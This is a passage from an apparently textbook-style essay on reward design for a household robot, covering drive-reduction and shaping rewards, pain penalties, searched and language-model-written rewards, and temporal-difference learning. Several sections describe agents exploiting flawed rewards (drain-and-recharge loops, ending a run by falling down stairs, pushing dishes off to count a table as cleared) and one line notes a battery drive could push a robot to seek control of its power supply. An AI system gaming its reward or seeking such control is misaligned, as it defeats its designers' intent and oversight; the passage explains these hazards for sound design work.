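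G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The robot can't change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so it can increase G only by reducing the bracketed term, the discounted sum of its future drives. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the setpoint, but the algebra also works for a robot that runs indefinitely, provided the drive stays bounded, as it does for a battery.

If γ is 1, the factor 1 − γ is zero and the bracket drops out. The rewards over T steps add up to D₀ − D_T, so the total depends only on the first and last states. Suppose the robot is at level 4, with a drive of 36. Charging fully at once gives a reward of 36. Letting the battery fall to level 2 first gives −28, and then charging fully gives 64, for the same total of 36. Without discounting, the robot has no reason to prefer the safer plan. With γ at 0.9, the delayed plan is worth −28 + 0.9 × 64, or 29.6, so charging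 at once is better.

Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a one-hour walk over a hill between two fixed points. If each metre down adds as much to the score as each metre up subtracts, and timing makes no difference, all routes score the same. If early steps count for more, the best route goes down quickly and stays at the bottom as long as possible. They offer this as an explanation of why animals discount future rewards.

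The choice of γ also changes how the battery reward compares with others. Staying at a drive of 36 forever yields 36 less total reward than dropping to zero immediately, whatever the value of γ. A task reward of 1 per step adds up to 100 when γ is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. An engineer who raises γ from 0.99 to 0.999 to help the robot plan further ahead therefore also makes the battery ten times less important relative to the task.

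### Potential-based shaping

A very similar formula gives the robot no reason to look after its battery. Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to help an agent learn a task faster. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this without changing which policy is best. The designer assigns a number Φ, called the potential, to every state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward. If the potential is the negative of the drive, the added reward is

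D(t) − γD(t+1)

The only difference from the drive-reduction reward is the γ. But now the return is

(D₀ − γD₁) + γ(D₁ − γD₂) + γ²(D₂ − γD₃) + … = D₀

When the rewards are added up, the drive at every later step cancels, so the robot gets the same total whether it keeps its battery full or lets it sit nearly empty. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that a term γᵀΦ is left over after T steps, but it vanishes over an infinite run if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

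Comparing the two rewards shows where the motivation comes from:

D(t) − D(t+1) = [D(t) − γD(t+1)] − (1 − γ)D(t+1)

Drive reduction is thus a shaping reward plus a small ongoing penalty for having a deficit. The penalty defines the robot's goal, and the shaping reward helps it learn sooner whether an action helped. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them that starts with the potential added to its estimates of each action's return. A designer could therefore get the same benefit as shaping by giving the robot better initial estimates.

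The choice between the formulas depends on whether charge matters for its own sake. If the robot also has a reward for clearing tables and the designer adds the shaping version, its best policy is still the one that clears the most tables, and it should charge only when that helps. With drive reduction, it may leave some dishes on the table to go and charge, and this change is intentional. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that the potential form is the only kind of transition reward guaranteed to preserve the best policy when the designer has no further knowledge of the environment.

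### Rewarding refills but not depletion

Suppose an engineer keeps the reward for a falling drive but drops the penalty for a rising one, perhaps because it seems harsh to penalize something the robot cannot avoid. A robot at level 10 can then let its battery run down to 4 without penalty, recharge to 10 for a reward of 36, and repeat the cycle. A robot that stays at level 10 earns nothing, so the best policy is to keep draining and recharging the battery, although the reward was intended to keep it full. Giving a point for each rise in charge has the same fault.

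Compressed into two steps with γ at 0.9, the cycle has a different value under each formula:

| Reward | Draining from 10 to 4 | Refilling, discounted | Value of the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refills only | 0 | +32.4 | +32.4 |
| Drive reduction | −36 | +32.4 | −3.6 |
| Potential-based shaping | −32.4 | +32.4 | 0 |

Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to rewards that do not have the potential form. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common misstatement of their theorem, that a loop produces no shaping reward. Individual steps can produce large positive rewards, as the refill does here. The theorem guarantees that the discounted total of the shaping rewards is the same for every policy, so looping cannot raise it. An engineer who sees a positive reward each time the robot docks should therefore check the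 negative rewards it received as its charge fell.

### When a run can end early

A simpler reward for the same goal is −D at every step. If the robot runs forever, this ranks policies exactly as drive reduction does, because the drive-reduction return equals D₀ plus (1 − γ) times the return from −D. The two rewards can rank policies differently when something can end the run.

Suppose a faulty charger can only hold the battery at level 6, where the drive is 16, and γ is 0.9. Under the −D rule, the robot receives −16 at every step, so carrying on for ever gives a discounted return of −160. Falling down the stairs ends the run after one last reward of −16. That return is higher by 144, so the robot's best policy is to fall down the stairs.

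Under drive reduction, carrying on earns 0, because the drive doesn't change, and the fall also earns 0. The algebra explains the tie. When a run stops after T steps, the last drive is left over as a cost of γᵀ⁻¹D_T. That is exactly what the robot would have paid for staying at D_T from then on:

γᵀ⁻¹D_T = (1 − γ)(γᵀ⁻¹D_T + γᵀD_T + γᵀ⁺¹D_T + …)

Under drive reduction, ending in deficit therefore counts the same as staying in deficit for ever, so the robot can't escape a shortage by ending the run. If it could run the battery flat in one step, it would earn 16 − 100, or −84. Under the −D rule, the same act would earn −100, which is still better than −160.

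Under drive reduction, a robot that falls down the stairs with a full battery receives no penalty, because the formula gives the end of an episode the same value as staying at the setpoint forever. The designer has to add a penalty for the fall or set the final drive to its maximum.

Programmers who know about shaping can make this worse by applying one of its rules to a drive-reduction reward. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the potential has to be zero in terminal states, or shaping may change the best policy. In a drive-reduction reward, the same rule would be a serious error. If the program sets the drive to zero when the battery dies, a robot at level 1 earns a reward of 81 for shutting down, as much as for a full recharge.

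*Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) experimentally compared several ways of defining the reward for such agents and found that the difference in drive worked best.

### Simulated agents with bodies

Hull's theory could not explain why an animal already at its setpoint would move away from it, as rats did in a 1980 experiment. The rats received alcohol every day after a distinctive cue. The alcohol lowered their body temperature on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance.

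Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this with 500 simulated agents. At the cue, each agent chose between starting a warming response and doing nothing, and an hour later its temperature fell whichever it had chosen. The value of a choice was the discounted sum of drive reductions over the next 24 hours. The agents learned to warm up because a small deviation beforehand prevented a larger one later. The task is very easy, with only two actions, but it shows that agents with this reward can learn to prepare for a deviation as well as correct one. A robot with the same reward could learn to charge beyond its setpoint before a long dinner.

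In another simulation, Keramati and Gutkin asked whether an agent could learn to avoid dangerous states without visiting them. The agent started 30 units from its setpoint and could move its internal state up or down by one unit per trial. In a million trials, it never went more than 40 units from the setpoint. Among 100,000 agents run for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61. An untrained agent chooses at random, so the chance of z moves in a row in the same direction is 2⁻ᶻ. It usually turns back early, and the penalties it has experienced make it less likely to go the same way again. This protection depends on dangerous states being many small steps away, so it would not help a robot that can drive off a landing in one move.

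The internal state in this model also stays constant when the agent does nothing, so an agent that has reached its setpoint can rest there for ever. In the continuous-time version by Laurençon and colleagues, the internal state drifts by itself, so the agent has to keep acting, and the reward is the rate at which the drive falls. They proved that maximising reward still minimises the discounted drive. Their simulated agent knew its drive function from the start but had to learn how its body worked. It lived in a closed two-dimensional space with resources at fixed places, where it could walk, run, turn, eat and sleep, and it became tired in two different ways. After training, maps of its learned predictions showed lower expected drive near whichever resource it lacked. The agent had learned where to go, though such maps don't measure how long it would survive.

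Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, trained a deep network to control eight joints of a simulated four-legged animal. The animal had two nutrient levels, each with a setpoint of 0, and lived in a walled area with ten red and ten blue food balls. In the basic version, each level fell by 0.00015 per step, eating a ball raised the matching level by 0.1, and the animal died if either level left the range from −1 to 1. An episode lasted at most 60,000 steps of 0.05 seconds, or 50 minutes. To hold both levels steady for that long, the animal had to eat about 90 balls of each colour. Its reward was 100 times the fall in the squared distance from the setpoints, minus small penalties for body tilt and motor effort.

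Because this drive is a sum of squares, being short of one nutrient doesn't reduce the reward for eating the other. Dying also loses the agent a lot of reward, since it can only die when its drive is high. The agents' long-term diets followed patterns that biologists have measured in real animals offered unbalanced food. Yoshida and colleagues could shift these patterns by changing the agent's metabolism or the weights on its two needs.

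The quadruped received its distances to the red and blue food directly from the simulator, so it did not have to learn to see. According to Yoshida and colleagues' 2025 review, other agents with drive-based rewards have learned from images, including one that controlled continuous movements. They can do this because the reward is not computed from the image, so it is correct even before the vision network is trained. The review cites a 2024 robot study as evidence that the method works outside simulation, but physical tests remain rare compared with simulated ones.

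An agent with several needs may benefit from learning to satisfy each one separately. The review describes work from 2023 in which separate modules each learned to satisfy one need and competed over the next action, which made the agent more efficient in complex environments. *Planning and Hierarchical Behaviors in Homeostatic Optimal Control* (2025), a conference abstract, reports that a simulated agent's behaviour could similarly be broken down into simple policies for single needs. Where resources were sparse, the agent stocked up on one before looking for others. Changing the setpoint could make the agent switch suddenly to different behaviour in the same environment, so a small change to a robot's target charge might have a large effect on its behaviour. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) extends the drive-difference reward to pairs of agents, and in one condition an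 agent can observe its partner's internal state as well as its own.

Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory covers only rewards with a matching regulatory system, not social rewards or novelty. A strong battery drive may also give a robot a reason to seek control over its power supply. This risk is part of the question of how to combine rewards.

### Pain

A force sensor needs a different formula. There is no ideal amount of force that the robot should try to maintain, since most of its work involves touching things gently. The natural rule is a one-sided penalty:

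penalty = w × max(0, F − F₀)

F is the measured force, F₀ is the threshold below which contact is harmless, and w is a weight. With a threshold of 20 newtons and a weight of 0.1, a knock of 50 newtons reduces the reward by 3, and a touch of 15 newtons leaves it unchanged.

The designer should penalize the force itself, not changes in it. If pain worked like the battery drive, the robot would lose reward when the force rose and regain it when the force fell. A knock lasting one step would give a reward of −3 and then +3 one step later, for a discounted total of only −0.03 with γ at 0.99. The battery formula works because charge is stored, so a deficit lasts until the robot corrects it. The force of a knock disappears at once, but the dent remains. If the robot had a sensor for accumulated damage, the drive formula would suit its readings well.

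A per-step penalty brings back the problem of early endings, because a robot that expects many more knocks can avoid them by ending the run. The designer must therefore make sure that no way of ending the run earns more total reward than carrying on carefully.

The sensor can also trigger a reflex that cuts the motor above a force limit. The reflex works the first time, but it acts only after contact has begun and does not teach the robot to approach the jug more slowly next time. A penalty teaches this because the value function comes to predict the knock from the situation before it. However, the robot needs some knocks to learn from, and it will accept more of them whenever the expected reward is large enough.

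A hard constraint removes that trade-off. The designer might cap the arm's speed so that it cannot hit anything with more than 60 newtons of force, regardless of the reward. Setting such a limit properly requires a reliable model of how much force each action produces, and the limit may rule out useful actions, such as a firm pull on a stuck drawer. A constraint on only the average number of knocks during training still allows individual knocks, and is closer to a penalty whose weight adjusts automatically.

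The household robot can use all of these, but their thresholds have to be coordinated. If the reflex cuts the motor at 20 newtons and the penalty starts at 30, the robot will rarely receive the penalty and may learn to rely on the reflex. It would be better to start the penalty at 20, trigger the reflex at 50 and cap the speed to guard against anything worse. The designer could also add a fixed penalty each time the reflex fires.

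### How large the penalty should be

Suppose an untrained robot reaching for a cup has a 10% chance of earning a reward of 10 and a 30% chance of a knock. Standing still earns 0. With a penalty of 50 per knock, reaching is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.3 × 50, or −14, so the robot does best to stand still, but then it never gets better at reaching. With a penalty of 2, reaching is worth 1 − 0.6, or 0.4, so the robot keeps trying, as it would with any penalty below about 3.3.

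A penalty of 2 may not remain right after training. By then, the robot may have a hasty method that succeeds 95% of the time with a 30% chance of a knock, and a careful method that succeeds 85% of the time with a 2% chance of one.

| Penalty per knock | Untrained reach | Hasty method | Careful method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 8.9 | 8.46 |
| 50 | −14 | −5.5 | 7.5 |

A penalty of 2 lets the robot start learning but then gives the hasty method the highest reward. A penalty of 50 favours the careful method, but an untrained robot may never discover it. The designer could raise the penalty as the robot improves, or begin with demonstrations so that its first attempts succeed more than 10% of the time. Padding the gripper and capping its speed at first would reduce the damage from early knocks, which would justify a low penalty. The designer can also choose the penalty by searching over many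 training runs.

The same arithmetic applies to the penalty for a real knock. If breaking a cup is as bad as failing to clear five tables, a penalty of 2 doesn't match what the designer wants, even if it works well during the first week.

### Pain as something the robot infers

A single force reading is ambiguous, so an agent could combine a series of readings to estimate whether something is wrong. Petrowski and Gašić (2026) built a simple agent of this kind in *Exploration Through Introspection*, although its readings came from its own reward signal rather than a force sensor.

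Their agent lived on a 7 × 7 grid with one food square. At each step it computed a "happiness" score from up to three parts: the food itself, how the result compared with its expectations, and how the result compared with a fixed aspiration level. A score below zero counted as a noxious reading. The agent estimated the probability that it was in pain with a hidden Markov model, a standard method for inferring an unseen state from noisy readings. It then multiplied this probability by a weight and subtracted the product from its reward.

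In the "normal pain" model, a noxious reading has a probability of 0.8 when the agent is in pain and 0.1 when it is not. If the agent starts with a 22% chance of being in pain, one noxious reading raises the estimate to about 70%, and one harmless reading lowers it to about 6%. Petrowski and Gašić also tested a "chronic pain" model, with parameters adapted from earlier research on pain perception. In the harder experiment, the food moved to another corner every 1,250 steps over a lifetime of 5,000 steps. The table shows the average number of steps that the best agents of each type spent on the food, over 300 runs.

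| Parts of the happiness score | No pain | Normal pain | Chronic pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food only | 1,587 | 3,102 | 4,143 |
| Food and expectations | 2,371 | 3,814 | 4,215 |
| Aspiration level only | 4,171 | 4,173 | 4,178 |
| All three | 4,195 | 4,210 | 4,236 |

Adding normal pain nearly doubled the score of the simplest agent, and adding chronic pain raised it to about 2.6 times the original. But pain made almost no difference to agents that compared their results with an aspiration level, and those agents did well without it. The search covered 312,130 reward functions for each environment. The versions with pain had an extra weight to adjust, which gave them more chances to find a good setting.

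Inferring pain contributes little to the chronic model's success. In its published parameters, a noxious reading has a probability of 0.6 whether or not the agent is in pain, so the agent's estimated probability of being in pain stays at about 78% whatever the readings are. The agent therefore loses a constant amount at every step, and its total reward reaches about zero only on the food. Petrowski and Gašić say that the chronic model approximates a constant deduction. If an agent's value estimates start at zero, this deduction makes every option it has tried look worse than those it hasn't, which keeps it searching when the food moves. A designer can get the same effect by subtracting a fixed number from the reward.

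Inference would be more useful to the household robot if it tracked damage. Petrowski and Gašić cite a 2025 preprint by Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour that models injury as a hidden state an animal must estimate while deciding how to act. A robot with a cracked finger may detect no unusual force when its hand is empty, but it should still avoid heavy pans. It could estimate the damage by comparing the force in each finger with the motor current that produced it. Both signals are available from the first day.

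## Choosing hard-wired rewards by search

The designer has to set many numbers in the formulas for hunger and pain by judgement, such as the weights and exponents in the drive function or the penalty for a knock. A computer can choose them instead, by training agents under many different rewards and keeping the reward whose agents do best. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, set out the general form of this search, which they call the optimal reward framework. It depends on a distinction between reward and fitness. The agent learns from the reward it receives at every step, but it never receives its fitness, which is the designer's score for its whole life.

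### The search as a procedure

The designer begins by fixing a fitness measure, a set of environments and a space of candidate rewards. For the table robot, fitness could be the number of tables cleared in the first month, minus five for each broken cup. The environments could be simulated kitchens, and the candidates could be different weightings of the battery, force and grip signals. The search then runs as follows:

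```
for each candidate reward r:
    repeat N times:
        pick a kitchen at random
        erase everything the agent has learned
        for each step from 1 to T:
            the agent acts, receives r and updates its policy
        record the fitness F of that whole life
    score of r = average of the N values of F
keep the candidate with the highest score
```

The innermost loop is ordinary reinforcement learning, and the outer loop compares rewards. In symbols, the search looks for

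r* = argmax E[ F(h) ]

where h is the history of one life under reward r in a randomly chosen environment. Singh and colleagues also repeat the procedure for several learning rates and exploration rates and count only each candidate's best average, so that a good reward doesn't lose because of a badly chosen learning rate.

The total number of steps in the search is the product of all these numbers. If three weights can each take five values, there are 125 candidates. With 20 kitchens per candidate and 10,000 steps per life, the search takes 25 million steps. A physical robot taking ten steps per second would need 29 days. Trying four learning rates would raise that to nearly four months, and also adding a fourth weight would raise it to about 19 months. Designers therefore usually search in simulation.

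The search is well suited to a robot with untrained perception because the robot doesn't have to compute its own fitness. A simulator tracks the position of every plate, and in a test kitchen a person can count the cleared tables. But the candidate rewards can use only signals the robot will have in a real home. If none of those signals identifies a dish, the search cannot produce a dish reward.

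### Boxes of food

In the first experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lived on a 6 × 6 grid with boxes in two of its four corners. The boxes stayed in place throughout a life, but their locations varied between lives. A closed box always contained food. When the agent opened it, the box was half-open for one step, and then the food escaped, so the agent had to eat immediately. An open box closed again with a probability of 0.1 per step. The agent's fitness was the number of meals it ate.

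The candidate rewards ignored the agent's location and assigned a value between −1 and 1 to each of seven combinations of hunger and box positions. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 candidates, whose values they had picked based on their experience with these environments. In the "constant" condition, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the "step" condition, a life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half.

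| Agent and boxes | Best reward, constant | Best reward, step |
|---|---|---|
| Full, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Full, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

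Both winning rewards are highest for eating. They are also higher for a half-open box than for any other state in which the agent is hungry, although opening a box adds nothing to fitness. In the step condition, this made the agent practise opening empty boxes, so when food appeared, it had already learned where to go. It also learned to run between the two boxes, because the trip usually took less time than waiting for a box to close.

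Singh and colleagues compared the winning rewards with "fitness-based" rewards, which have one value for eating and a lower one for everything else. In both conditions, the winner finished ahead of the best fitness-based reward and far ahead of the best reward that gave zero for not eating. They show the margins only as curves, without totals. Agents with the best fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box. That reward included a small penalty for every hungry step, which encourages exploration in the same way as the constant deduction in Petrowski and Gašić's chronic pain model.

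An earlier experiment, in Singh, Lewis and Barto's *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), is closer to the robot's battery problem. The agent had separate sources of food and water. Only eating raised its fitness, but it could not eat while thirsty. Of the 3,240 candidate rewards, all those that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04, and results were sensitive to its size. Some rewards made relief from thirst so valuable that the agent ate too little. Charging lets the robot keep clearing tables, much as drinking let the agent eat, so a battery reward can be useful even to a designer who cares only about cleared tables. But a badly chosen weight could make the robot perform worse than it would with no battery reward.

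### Worms in hidden places

The second experiment in the 2010 paper used a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and the agent could detect it only from the same square. After the agent ate it, another worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The candidate rewards had the form

r = β₁ × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

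where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. The second term rewards the agent for doing things it hasn't done recently.

| Reward | β₁ | β₂ | Average worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent planned with a world model learned from experience. The model treated the current observation as a complete description of the situation, so it kept predicting food where the agent had found food before. With the fitness-based reward, the agent usually got stuck after eating about one worm. With the winning reward, it kept searching the corridors and ate about 376 times as many worms. It ate nearly seven times as many as an agent moving at random, which is a fairer comparison.

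### Why the best reward can differ from fitness

An agent would need only a fitness-based reward if it had unlimited time, a stable environment and a learning method that always finds the best policy. The agents in the box experiment did not live long enough for that reward alone to be enough. The worm-hunting agent would have failed with it even given unlimited time, because its model could not keep track of which corridors it had already checked. The reward for neglected actions compensated for its poor memory.

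The best reward therefore depends on the agent as well as the task. If an engineer gave the worm-hunting agent a better memory, a different reward would probably work best. A reward tuned for one version of the table robot may likewise not suit the next version, even in the same kitchens.

Potential-based shaping cannot correct these limitations, because it leaves the best policy unchanged. With the worm-hunting agent's faulty model, the best policy under the fitness-based reward gets stuck. In the step condition, a shaping bonus for opening boxes would act like a higher starting estimate, and 10,000 steps without food could erase its effect before it became useful.

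These results qualify Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook advice that a reward should specify what a robot should achieve, not how. Singh and colleagues still recommend this advice to people who write rewards by hand, because agents often learn to collect rewards for subgoals without reaching the real goal. The winning rewards in their search contain knowledge about how to succeed, but they were selected through extensive testing against a separate measure of success.

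### A continuum from eating to exploring

Psychologists call behaviour extrinsically motivated when its purpose is a particular outcome, such as food, and intrinsically motivated when an animal does it for its own sake, as in play. Singh and colleagues argue that the difference is one of degree. In their experiments, eating and opening boxes both became rewarding because agents with those rewards had higher fitness, though eating is more directly connected to fitness. In nature, even eating is a means to reproductive success, and they consider sex more directly connected to that success than childhood play is.

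The framework also explains which knowledge belongs in the reward and which the agent should learn. In every version of the box world, food is in boxes, so the search can build that fact into the reward. The boxes are in different corners in different versions, so each agent has to learn their locations through its value function. The time since an action was last taken is available in any environment, because the agent keeps the count itself. This may be why rewards for curiosity often depend on internal signals.

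In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield doubt that evolution could have specified all human rewards in this way. They accept built-in mechanisms for needs such as hunger and fatigue, but a hamburger is worth less to someone nervous before an exam, or to a committed vegetarian. They propose that people form new setpoints during life, for things like financial stability or moral worth. If they are right, evolution selected a way of acquiring goals as well as a set of rewards.

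### Evolved creatures

*Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) gives an early example of evolved rewards. Its simulated creatures lived on a grid with food, predators and hiding places. A creature died if it ran out of energy, and could reproduce once it had stored enough. Selection happened through survival and reproduction, without an explicit fitness formula.

Each creature inherited a fixed neural network that scored its current situation and a second network that chose its movements. The second network learned from experience, using the change in score from one step to the next as its reward. If the fixed network gave high scores near food, the creature would be rewarded for approaching food. This reward has the same form as a reward for reducing a drive, except that evolution chose the scoring function. Singh, Lewis and Barto describe this as evolving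 a secondary reward directly, because the score works like an inherited value function.

Ackley and Littman found that evolution and learning together produced more successful populations than either alone. Learning alone came fairly close to the combination, but evolution alone did much worse. In one long run, the genes that made nearness to food rewarding varied little in early generations. Later they varied more, while the genes for initial movements became more uniform. By then, creatures were probably born approaching food and no longer needed a reward to teach them to do so.

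### Learning a reward by gradient

Testing every candidate is impractical when a reward function has thousands of adjustable numbers. Gradient-based meta-learning instead calculates how a small change to each number would affect fitness. Let η be the reward's parameters and θ the policy's. One learning update gives

θ′ = θ + α g(θ, η)

where α is the learning rate and g is the direction that improves the policy under the current reward. The fitness of the new policy depends on η through θ′, so the chain rule gives

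dF/dη = α (∂g/∂η)ᵀ ∇F(θ′)

If the derivative of fitness with respect to the knock penalty is positive, a slightly larger penalty would have produced a fitter policy, so the program increases the penalty. Zheng, Oh and Singh used this approach in 2018 to learn a reward function. Calculating the effect over many updates takes a lot of memory, so programs often calculate it over only a few. They could then miss the value of practising on empty boxes, because the benefit came thousands of steps later.

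In *Can reinforcement learning model learning across development?*, Sandbrink, Christian and colleagues (2024) used a related method to learn a tendency to explore instead of a reward function. Their agent made 100 choices per life among ten options with unknown payoffs. Half of its behaviour came from a simple learner that started afresh each life, and half from a network trained over 500,000 lives. The agent averaged 87.7, against 72.9 for a standard exploration rule and 59.9 for an agent that chose at random half the time. When the same option was best in every life, the network favoured it from the first step, much like an instinct. Sandbrink and colleagues expect that a network trained to solve the task directly would do better, but such a network would not show how an agent learns values from scratch.

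### Reward programs written by language models

A language model can write candidate rewards as code. The best-known system, NVIDIA's Eureka, gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task. GPT-4 wrote a batch of reward functions, Eureka trained an agent on each one, and GPT-4 used the results to write the next batch. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), Eureka matched human experts in 83% of 29 environments, including one in which a robot hand spun a pen.

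In the optimal reward framework, the language model changes only how candidate rewards are generated. The designer still has to provide a fitness measure, as *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out about Eureka. If that measure counts a table as cleared when the dishes are on the floor, the search will favour rewards that teach the robot to push the dishes off.

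The strongest recent results are in *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Its system gives the language model three roles: proposing unusual rewards, making cautious repairs and combining successful programs. It tests 16 candidates per round and keeps the best five found so far, whereas Eureka builds only on the previous round and can lose a good reward. *R2E* compares its system with Eureka, REvolve (which originally relied on human feedback) and the tree-search method from *RF-Agent* (2026), using the same language model for all of them.

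On the scale below, 0 is the result of rewarding only success, and 1 is the result of a reward written by the benchmark's researchers. The last column is calculated from the published scores for individual tasks.

| Reward | Reported average, six tasks | Average without the cabinet task |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| REvolve | 1.85 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
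| R2E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

Much of R2E's apparent lead over human experts comes from one task, opening a cabinet, where the experts' reward worked poorly and R2E scored about eight times as high. Without that task, the ranking stays the same, but R2E's advantage over the experts falls from 149% to 36%. REvolve's task scores average 1.97, not the reported 1.85. Chang and colleagues also report the highest average success rates on eight tasks for two robot hands.

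Every candidate still needs a full training run, so a better language model saves time mainly if it needs fewer attempts. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra in a Eureka-style search with just two rounds of two candidates. A designer can also start from a reward that already works. For robot navigation, *EvoNav* (2026) gave the language model a simplified version of an existing reward to modify.

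Most of this code would not run on the household robot, because it uses variables that exist only in a simulator. The designer could use such a reward in simulation and transfer only the trained policy to the robot. For the robot to learn in a real home, the designer would have to restrict the language model to signals such as readings from the gauge and force sensors.

### When a reward meets a new environment

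A search fits the reward to the environments used in the search. The standard example from evolution is the taste for sugar. When sweet food was scarce, liking it helped people get enough energy. Now that sweets are cheap and plentiful, the same taste leads many people to eat more than is good for them.

The winning reward in the worm experiment could fail in a similar way. Suppose a new worm always appeared immediately in the same square, so the agent could eat at every step by staying there. It would repeat the same action in the same state, so c would be 1 and its reward would be only 0.147 per step. An action it had last taken ten steps earlier would earn 0.989 × 0.9, or about 0.89. The agent would earn more reward by leaving the food and wandering, so more training would not correct this behavior.

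To detect the problem, the designer should set some environments aside before the search, then train new agents in them with the winning reward and measure their fitness, which could fall even while their reward remained high. The designer should also compare these agents with others that use a simple reward or exploration rule in the same environments, since some environments are harder for every agent.

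In one of Sandbrink and colleagues' tasks, their network lost its large advantage over a simpler agent when tested outside its training range. The payoffs in this task could change after each choice. The researchers trained the network on problems where the chance of a change was below a third or above two thirds, then also tested it at 50%. At 10%, the network earned 47 and the simpler agent, which chose at random half the time, earned 20. At 50%, the network earned 12 and the simpler agent earned 17. The simpler agent's average had a standard error of 5, so its lead at 50% may be due to chance.

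Testing with new random seeds is less demanding. Chang and colleagues retrain agents on their winning reward with five seeds, which guards against a lucky training run but leaves the task unchanged. In the box experiment, which had only six possible arrangements, Singh and colleagues tested their rewards on the same arrangements they used for the search.

For the table robot, the designer could search for a reward using 40 simulated kitchens and keep ten others for testing. The test kitchens should differ in important ways, such as having stiffer drawers or a charger in another room. Suppose the robot clears more tables when trained with the winning reward than with a simple hand-written one in the first 40 kitchens, but fewer in the other ten. The search has then fitted the reward too closely to the first 40. If the designer uses the test results to choose a different reward, the ten kitchens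 have become part of the search, and the next test needs new ones.

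## Learning what predicts a hard-wired reward

Whether the designer sets the knock penalty by hand or finds it by search, the penalty arrives only when the force sensors register a knock, too late to prevent it. To avoid later knocks, the robot has to learn which sights and sounds precede a knock. Its value function can learn this from the penalty alone. The designer doesn't need to know in advance which unit of the network will respond to a given sound, because training strengthens the connections from whichever units help predict the penalty.

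### The temporal-difference update

Suppose the kitchen has a dishwasher whose door drops open at the end of its cycle. The dishwasher chimes, and one step later the door hits the robot's arm, for a reward of −10. Temporal-difference learning, the standard method for learning values, compares each prediction with what happens one step later. The difference is the prediction error, δ:

δ = R(t+1) + γV(next state) − V(current state)

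The program then corrects the earlier prediction by a fraction α of the error, where α is the learning rate:

V(current state) ← V(current state) + αδ

Suppose α is 0.5 and no other reward follows the knock. The chime starts with a value of 0. The first knock produces an error of −10, so the value falls to −5. The second error is −5, which takes the value to −7.5, and the third takes it to −8.75. After n knocks the value is −10(1 − 0.5ⁿ), which approaches −10.

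The owner then repairs the door. Nothing follows the next chime, so the error is 0 − (−8.75), or +8.75, and the value rises to about −4.38. Psychologists call this gradual loss of a learned response extinction.

The program also learns values for earlier cues. Suppose a light on the dishwasher comes on one step before the chime, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. No knock directly follows the light, so the program moves the light's value toward 0.9 times the chime's value.

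| Cycle | Knock? | Value of chime | Value of light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | −7.5 | −2.25 |
| 3 | Yes | −8.75 | −4.5 |
| 4 | No | −4.38 | −6.19 |
| 5 | No | −2.19 | −5.06 |
| 6 | No | −1.09 | −3.52 |

In cycle 4 the door no longer hits anything, but the light's value gets worse because the program updates it using the chime's old value of −8.75. An engineer who checked only the light after the repair might conclude that the door was still faulty.

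### Many short-term predictors

A single value represents how good or bad the robot's prospects are, but it doesn't identify the reason. A value of −8.75 might mean a knock is coming or the battery is running out, and the robot should respond differently to each. Byrnes proposes that the brain avoids this problem by learning many predictions at once. He describes the basic component in *The Short-Term Predictor*, the fourth post in his series.

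Byrnes gives the example of a golfer who hears someone shout "Fore!" and half a second later gets hit in the face. After enough repetitions, the golfer flinches at the shout. Byrnes's predictor has three connections to the rest of the brain. The "supervisor" is the signal it learns to predict, here the blow. The "context" is any other information that might help, and the "output" is the prediction, which triggers the flinch. In his simplest version, the circuit finds the context lines that tend to fire 0.3 seconds before the supervisor and connects them to the output.

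The context can include irrelevant signals. Suppose the robot has a knock predictor whose target is 10 when a knock follows and 0 otherwise. One unit responds to the chime and another to the ceiling lamp, and the prediction is the sum of the active units' weights. Both units are active at the first knock, so with a learning rate of 0.5 both weights rise from 0 to 5. When the lamp is later on without a chime or a knock, its weight drops to 2.5. The next chime and knock raise the chime's weight to 6.25 and the lamp's to 3.75, and another period with only the lamp on lowers the lamp's to about 1.9. If this pattern continues, the chime's weight approaches 10 and the lamp's approaches 0.

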